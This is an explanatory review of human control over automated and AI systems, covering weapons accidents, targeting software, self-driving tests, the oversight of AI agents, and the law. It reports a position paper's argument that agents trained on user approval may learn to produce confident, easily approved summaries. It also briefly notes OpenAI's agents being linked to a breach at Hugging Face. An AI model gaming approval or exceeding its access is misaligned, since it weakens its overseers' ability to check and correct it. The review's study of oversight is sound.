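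Tiebosch argues that these results support the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which requires a system to respond to human reasons. People seem to feel in control when a machine does what they want for the reasons they care about, even if it ignores a proximal reason for the sake of a distal one. Other experiments have found that the sense of agency declines as automation increases, which Tiebosch thinks is also compatible with the theory.

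The experiments suggest that people could be comfortable with the kind of control the theory describes, but they don't show that it is control. If people feel in control because a task goes well, they may feel the same when it goes well by luck. The air-defence commander might feel fully in control when the interceptor hits what she believes is a missile, and feel differently when she learns that it was an airliner, although her control over the launch has not changed. Engineers who relied on users' ratings might also learn to make users feel in control without giving them control. Self-reports can reveal that an operator is confused or detached, but they need to be checked against what happens when the operator tries to change the outcome.

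### What overseeing does to the overseer

Most experiments are too short to show the effects of supervising a machine for months. The West Point survey, for example, took a median of 12 minutes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the longer term in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper published in August 2026. They review research on automation, apply it to AI agents, and argue that overseeing these agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

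An AI agent can produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, while repeatedly asking for permission to continue. The user may tire of approving requests and stop reading them closely. She then loses track of what the agent is doing and gets less practice at the task she is supposed to judge. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem the "irony of automation": the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

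If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train an AI agent on it, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. Users would then read even less, their approvals would become an even worse guide for training, and the cycle could repeat.

The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users mistook fluent writing or citations for accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. They also rely on programmers' own reports of boredom, and on early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. This last finding may show only that people do less mental work while a machine does it for them. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after months of using it, and compare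 them with others who had kept working unaided. For doctors, *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a recent review that treats deskilling as a long-term risk rather than a direct consequence of using AI.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Airline pilots, for example, have long had to monitor automation that acts as they watch. But the difference suggests that users may need help from the people who design the agent and organise the work.

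The paper lists many remedies in six categories but reports no trials of its own. The experiments above provide indirect evidence for some of the remedies.

| Category | Examples | Related experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's; answering a question before approving | Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance |
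| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; reviewing related actions together | Guideline compliance was best when person and agent divided the patients, with 21 lay participants |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planting known errors; tracking whether reviews get shorter | None of the experiments above tested this |
| Training and exercises | Doing the task regularly without AI; learning what errors to expect | Cadets and more highly trained residents showed less automation bias, but neither study assigned training at random |
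| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotations and shifts | None directly, though people corrected fewer errors when correction took more effort |
| Role design | Keeping the overseer separate from those who benefit from approval; rewarding careful review | None of the experiments above tested this |

The evidence for better explanations, a popular remedy, is mixed. More detailed information removed the Israeli participants' preference for human sources, which helps if the problem is unjustified distrust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a user may accept an explanation without examining it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) object to such deference because it interferes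 with the operator's agency. They prefer tools that make people stop and question a recommendation.

Planted errors let an organisation measure its own reviewers' performance. A hospital could mix 50 known errors into a reviewer's work over several months. If she caught 15, her detection rate would be about 30 per cent, the same as the reviewer's in the invented example. An audit could estimate how often she overrode correct recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, which managers might use to judge staff instead of helping them. Reviewers might also concentrate on spotting the planted errors.

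With both figures, the hospital could tell which remedy was worth trying. In the invented example, if the reviewer caught 80 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 30, total errors would fall from 73 to 48, just below the 50 that the software makes alone. If she still caught 30 per cent but overrode only 1 per cent of correct recommendations, the total would fall to about 45. Training that only made her more suspicious might increase both rates and do more harm than good. If no affordable change brought the total below 50, and the errors she caught were no worse than the ones she added, the hospital could not justify her review on safety grounds. It would have to improve the software or the rules for using it, and decide separately whether patients are owed a human decision.

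## What happens to human control in deployed systems

A hospital that plants errors to test its reviewer knows exactly what the reviewer should have caught. Investigators of a real accident have to work backwards from the damage, often with incomplete records, but they can see influences that a short experiment leaves out, such as years of training, missing equipment and pressure from superiors. Their findings are easier to compare if we ask, for each case, who formally had control, who could have changed the outcome, and at what stage.

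### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army had come to rely on the system's automation. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot.

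In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many more things can cause errors, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system, and it then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

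The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into how a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado on 22 March 2003, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both members of the Tornado's crew.

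The Patriot crew formally had control and could have changed the outcome by waiting, because the software would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry identified eight contributory factors, and its account suggests who could have addressed each.

| Factor | What went wrong | Who could have changed it |
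|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad | Those who specified and programmed the software |
| Rules of engagement | The rules did not stop crews from firing on a friendly aircraft with the wrong label | Commanders |
| Doctrine and training | Crews practised on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms | Army trainers |
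| Isolated battery | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Those who deployed the battery without it |
| Identification codes | The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes for recognising friendly aircraft | The battery and its headquarters |
| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault that the cockpit warning probably did not show | The aircraft's designers and engineers |
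| Routes | Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account | Airspace planners |
| Instructions | Guidance for aircrew on flying without a working transponder was misleading | Those who wrote it |

Almost all these people could have acted before the Tornado took off. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, not that it was in automatic mode. A better picture of the airspace around it would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

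The second shooting happened partly because commanders had tried to restore human control. After the loss of the Tornado, they kept the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley explains that the interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile, found none, and hit the F-18.

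In the real air-defence unit, an order led to a launch it was not meant to cause, whereas the interceptor in the imagined unit would not have launched if the commander had meant to hold fire. The commanders had added a human decision, but the director either didn't know or didn't remember what his decision would cause. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not called off the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

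#### How bad was Patriot's record?

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, and the US Army Research Laboratory called this rate of 18 per cent unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

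Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. This rate and the 18 per cent figure describe the same two shootings. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare mistake made up a large share of the engagements, as in the earlier example of the thousand airliners.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but the war in Iraq had not involved such attacks. The people who chose how to operate Patriot there could have taken account of the number of friendly aircraft. Planners knew that number, and the crew at the console could not change it.

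After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. This was certainly human control, but there was often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrived, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

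The shootings also bear on the objection that working with machines erodes the skills people need to oversee them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army admitted in a briefing that some of the officers' skills in following everything in the air had "atrophied", and that it had trained them for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles. Automation made this emphasis seem reasonable, but the Army chose it and could have kept teaching the other skills.

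### How a smaller role became normal

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that armed forces have gradually accepted a smaller role for operators. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examined four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Over several decades, designers automated one task after another, and operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which is extremely difficult even though it may look like a small job.

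Bode and Watts think this smaller role became an unspoken norm through use, and that the norm now undermines diplomats' attempts to agree on a stricter one. They argue that to have control at the moment of attack, an operator must understand how the system works and fails, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. In their view, weapons should not be developed beyond the point where operators can do all three.

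The evidence for a norm is indirect. A catalogue of technical features cannot show how crews use them, and the four systems studied in detail were chosen because something had gone wrong. The Air Force's decision in 2003 also shows that a military can object to a diminished human role. Bode and Watts acknowledge that accidents have led to changes in tactics, but find no wider reconsideration of whether to keep adding automation. Hawley's account supports this finding. The Army improved its training by teaching crews to question Patriot's labels, but did not make the training substantially longer. US rules required "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined, and Hawley says that in practice this could mean little more than having a person at the console.

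Their other cases are less clearly about automation. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew disregarded instruments that correctly showed whether the airliner was climbing or descending. The crew trusted the machine too little, which is the opposite of the Patriot crews' mistake.

In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. Their superiors had warned them to expect cruise missiles. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw, and they tried to get authorisation but could not get a message through. Iranian officials blamed human error. Bode and Watts object that this draws attention away from how the technology shapes the decision, and that people at the bottom of the chain of command are often held responsible for faults in design and organisation.

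They also think that the Iranian crew was probably operating the system manually, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If that is right, the software may have contributed little to the mistake. But like the Patriot battery in Kuwait, the crew had poor information about the surrounding air traffic. A better link to the wider air-defence network might have prevented either shooting, whatever mode the weapons were in.

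### Decision support in targeting

An air-defence crew has seconds to decide, but officers who choose ground targets often have hours or days. When these officers still check very little, their orders and workload are a more likely explanation than the speed of the attack.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that Israel's army was said to have used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. According to their sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. The army had checked a sample and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time, and it then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If the 10 per cent error rate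 held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly, although being on the list did not always lead to an attack.

The army denied that it used an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because neither the system nor the records of its use are public.

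In experiments by Shereshevsky and colleagues, Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted human intelligence officers. This finding is compatible with the report, because participants in an experiment judge a proposed strike on its merits, while the officers in the report described having permission from their superiors to skip the checks. A sceptical officer under such a policy may still approve a target in 20 seconds. If the report is accurate, the people who could have changed most of the outcomes were those who set the policy after seeing the error rate.

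#### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) is the most detailed account of decision support from that year. It draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

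The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that it was separate from the base by 2017 and had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

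Before the attack, planners entered the site into Maven, software made by Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The site became a recommended target for the first day of the war, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Staff had previously spent hours preparing such lists, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. The list then went through further stages of review.

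Some personnel expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. People who knew the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. So some users thought the software was doing a check that Palantir considered the users' job.

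These users may have relied on the software to do something nobody had asked it to do, which differs from the automation bias measured in experiments. Telling officers to be more sceptical of its recommendations might not have helped much, since the recommendation followed from the data in the database. They needed to know which checks had been done. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

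Human review might also have helped. Teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had often reviewed targets in recent years, though no rule required it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent in total, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the school. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the group out of the planning. They were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake.

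Many officers formally had control at successive stages, but the simplest remedy was available seven years earlier, when someone could have moved the analyst's remarks into the right database. The remarks were correct but reached nobody who could act on them. The case illustrates Bode's warning that concentrating on the human at the end of the process diverts attention from how data is prepared.

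The account comes from anonymous officials describing a report that outsiders have not seen, and these officials had reasons to present the disaster in particular ways. Some details are also hard to reconcile. The Free Press Journal mentions an earlier report that officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, even though older commercial images did. It is also unclear how much the software contributed compared with the deadline, the staff cuts and the old database. A planner working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building.

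### Tempe and the moral crumple zone

Investigators can usually publish more about civilian cases. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising it alone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. But the software made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crossing, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. It had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the journey and looked up too late.

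The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and thought that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely used its recordings from inside the cars to check whether operators were paying attention. Uber knew, or should have known, that people find it hard to keep watching a machine that almost always works.

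Vasquez formally had control and, unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, could see for herself what was in front of her. Uber's engineers and managers could have changed the outcome months earlier. In 2019, a prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminally charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish took her term "moral crumple zone" from car design. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

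Elish's idea describes how blame was divided after Tempe better than it describes Vasquez's control of the car. She had enough control to be at fault if she was not watching, so it would be wrong to treat her as a powerless scapegoat. But her fault does not explain why nobody at Uber faced charges for decisions that made inattention more likely and more dangerous. The tactical director in the F-18 case fits the idea better because he did not realise what his order would do, though even he briefly had the chance to abort the missile.

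### Drivers and caseworkers

Accident reports contain little information about supervision on ordinary days. Interviews are more useful for this, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In 2023, Sina Nordhoff and colleagues, including Calvert, published interviews with 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Drivers have to supervise both systems. Some said they had become complacent, taken their hands off the wheel or let their minds wander. A few had hung weights on the steering wheel to get around the system that checks for hands, or had fallen asleep.

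These drivers had volunteered to talk about the software, so we cannot tell from the interviews how common such behaviour is. But the interviews show that some drivers deliberately give up the control that the manufacturer relies on them to keep. A better understanding of the software might not change this, since a driver who hangs a weight on the wheel already understands how the software checks for hands.

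Some of the clearest evidence that human control can work comes from caseworkers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score from a statistical model before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. This was true even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

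The workers could compare the score with the call they had heard and with the family's records. The Patriot crew had only a symbol and a radio relay to go on, and a minute to decide. In interviews that Anna Kawakami and colleagues published in 2022, workers at the same agency said they used details of a family's situation that the model did not include, and described pressure from the organisation over how they used the score. An agency could therefore weaken this control without changing the software, for instance by questioning every worker who disagreed with the score.

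The result is valuable because it comes from an unstaged fault in normal work. But it comes from only one agency, and a worker who disagrees with a wrong score may still make the wrong decision about the child.

### People supervising AI agents

Users of AI agents also have to decide how much to check, and evidence from real use is still limited. In February 2026, Anthropic published usage figures for Claude Code, its agent for writing software. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

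People might be moving from approving every step to watching for trouble, which could be a good use of their attention. Or they might interrupt more because an agent with more freedom does more that needs interrupting. We can't tell which explanation is right because the figures don't include how many of the agent's mistakes each group missed. The figures also come from the company that sells the product and mostly concern people who write software. Programmers can often undo an agent's mistake, unlike someone whose agent has sent an email.

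Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, explain why experience may not make people better at judging when to rely on a system. Each satisfactory result encourages people to rely on it more, while serious failures may be too rare to correct them. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in 1,000 tasks. A user who gives it 200 tasks has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing one (0.999²⁰⁰), and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that checking is a waste of time. An organisation with 500 such users would expect about 100 serious mistakes. If users report the mistakes they find, the organisation can learn about a risk that most of them could not detect from their own experience.

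Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that low-risk actions run automatically, medium-risk actions wait for approval from a person who has seen the evidence, and high-risk actions require independent verification. They also want something outside the model to authorise its actions, and a record of the evidence and the rule behind each one. Their account of the danger is plausible, but the paper synthesises other research and contains no new data on how often oversight fails.

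In July 2026, OpenAI linked its own agents to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face days after it happened. The remedy was organisational and included pausing some of OpenAI's training.

### Was control missing, or was it somewhere else?

In each of the best-documented failures, someone away from the console could have changed the outcome. This is weak evidence that designers and managers had control all along and were not held to account, because investigators find such people after almost any accident. They start from the outcome and look for whatever could have prevented it. Finding eight contributory factors therefore does not show that eight people were in control. For example, if an engineer had repaired the Tornado's transponder on an earlier occasion, that engineer would have had no reason to expect a missile crew to depend on it.

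Warnings from before an accident are better evidence, because hindsight cannot have influenced them. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of using Patriot in automatic mode and tried to persuade the people who developed the system and its training, but nobody acted on his warning. After the shootings, one of the Army's investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The Defense Science Board also noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had done badly in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Army therefore had control by any reasonable standard, even if it failed to use it, because it had the information and authority to reduce the risk and years in which to do so.

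Minab is harder to judge. The analyst had the information, but someone else had the authority to correct the database. Unless that second person knew, or had a duty to find out, neither of them had control over whether the school stayed on the list. An organisation that separates information from authority has lost some of its control, and whoever decided to keep the systems separate may be answerable for that. For Lavender, if the officers' account is true, the people who set the policy knew the error rate and had the authority to act on it.

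These cases cannot show how often human control works, because people investigate accidents, while a launch that an operator rightly prevented may leave only a log entry. Ships have used automated defences for decades. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the British Parliament that the Phalanx gun can engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision once it is in automatic mode. Long use without a public disaster might mean that crews choose well when to switch it on, or that few aircraft have come close enough to test the crews' judgement. Even Patriot's successes against nine ballistic missiles do not show what the operators contributed.

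Military secrecy widens the gap. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. At the end of 2026, Anews noted that public information still does not always show how far people took part in individual attacks with autonomous weapons. To compare failures with successes, researchers would need records of cancelled launches, rejected targets and near misses, which armed forces seldom publish.

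Accountability for Minab was also unsettled late in the year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there, though its report is not binding. The Los Angeles Times reports that the mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials told reporters that the Pentagon's own investigation had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to delay the Pentagon's report until after the elections, while the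 Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Without that report, the public cannot find out who was able to correct the database or who decided that the civilian-harm team would not look at the list.

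## What the law requires, and legal designs that rely less on an overseer

A law could require an army to name the person who keeps its target database accurate, and to give that person the authority to fix it. The main rules on AI and weapons mostly concern someone closer to the machine, although they also put duties on the organisations around that person. Several lawyers and policy researchers doubt that an overseer can do what such rules require. Some would make institutions prove that oversight works, and others would make companies or states pay for harm even when nobody was at fault. A ban is also an option for the most dangerous uses.

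### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or forms part of a medical device. It exempts purely military systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

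- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

Article 14 describes abilities of individuals, so it places control with them, but organisations must make that control possible. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. Before first use, public bodies and some private companies must assess the effects on people's rights and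 describe how oversight will work.

The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second confirmation adds little if both people look at the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police and border authorities.

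Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. The overseer's job is hard because mistakes that engineers could not prevent may also be difficult to see. Gaube and colleagues therefore propose at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they arrive, a developer checks for falling accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer can order the developer to retrain the system. The Act's duties to monitor and suspend a system support oversight by the developer and compliance officer, which does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake within seconds.

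The Act's main weakness for safety is that it requires effective oversight without specifying how many errors an overseer must catch. Even if a provider warned radiologists about automation bias and they remembered the warning, they could still follow wrong suggestions, as many did in the mammogram experiment.

The Act does better on responsibility. Providers and deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking these duties. An employer can still discipline the overseer, but it cannot meet its own duties just by having someone to blame.

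The Act also gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. April, the applicant in Kozlovski's example, could use this right to ask why the employer had rejected her. Explaining the decision would show her some respect, but the explanation would have limited use if the employer could not understand how the program worked either.

Nobody can yet tell how well these rules work, because most of the high-risk duties have not begun. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

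### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive

The main policy for American weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and the situation. It also said that human judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require controlling it manually or judging each target.

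The rest of the directive concerns the system more than the operator. Officials must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Crews need training and an interface they can readily understand. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. This resembles anticipatory oversight, backed by engineering tests. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a munition that circles for nine hours could pass if officials accepted that a commander might intend it.

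Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, and the armed forces must then notify Congress. The review does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks by firing at material targets, so an air-defence unit like the one in the example could be exempt. Planning software such as Maven seems to fall outside the directive altogether because it isn't part of a weapon, even though it can influence which building a weapon hits.

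The Pentagon last published a revision in January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The new version had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz discuss in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command instead of outside regulators.

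That arrangement can work well for safety, since the Pentagon has the engineers, the test ranges and the power to withdraw a weapon, but it works less well for responsibility. The directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and it gives the family of someone killed by mistake no claim against anybody. It also permits attacks in which nobody considers the particular person the weapon will kill, so it does not meet Sparrow's demand for respect.

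### What states agreed in Geneva

On 4 September 2026, after three years of meetings, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. A week later, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them to a preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic and unofficial transcript, he said the text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict.

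The word order could affect whether the control must be human. The CCW GGE LAWS (2025) draft of December had used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair's phrase attaches it only to "judgment". On a strict reading, software that keeps a weapon inside a permitted area could then supply the control, while officers supply the judgment when they choose the area. This would be a form of system-level control.

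Delegates had discussed this possibility for some time. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked in 2025 whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. On the day the group adopted its report, Turkey said the text does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also said the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

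#### What the text leaves out

If control belongs to the whole system, a treaty has to cover the decisions that engineers and officials make before anyone launches a weapon. Much of the language about those decisions was removed in the last week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. IANS adds that Russia and the United States forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

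The text kept some of what system-level control requires. The chair described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and a requirement that people be able to understand its use and its likely effects in different circumstances. In March, Stop Killer Robots had welcomed measures to give users a "functional understanding" of their weapons in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). Functional understanding is the looser of Kozlovski's two standards and requires only that users know how a system typically behaves.

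The experts also agreed on which weapons they were discussing, a question that had divided governments for years. The chair explained that a system counts if it is capable of selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its designers' purpose or its main function. This includes a system that chooses among targets in a class people have specified, but not one that only engages a particular group people have picked out, such as one formation of vehicles. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even when its crew approve every launch, because it could still select targets without them.

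#### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 November. States had to decide whether to turn the elements into a treaty. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, and during the conference Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the Convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

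The positions were as follows:

- **Russia** considers existing humanitarian law fully applicable and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.
- **The United States** opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, Anews reports, and had joined Russia in weakening the September text.
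- **The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)**, which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states during the conference to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".
- **Austria and other supporters of a treaty** wanted a mandate to negotiate. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and that different national interpretations could undermine the law.

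Supporters of new rules see an accountability gap because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, according to a March Reuters report carried by ThePrint. As stated, this argument is weak, since the people who deploy a machine keep their obligations. Matthias and Sparrow described a gap that arises because those people may have been unable to foresee what the machine would do. Austria's argument is better. If every state chooses its own form of control, one army can give a commander ten minutes to check a label while another allows ten seconds, and both can claim to comply.

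*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a critical account of the conference's last night. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. This became a proposal for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", and delegates later dropped even the presumption that the instrument would become a protocol. At about two in the morning, they were considering an offer to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to these words, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

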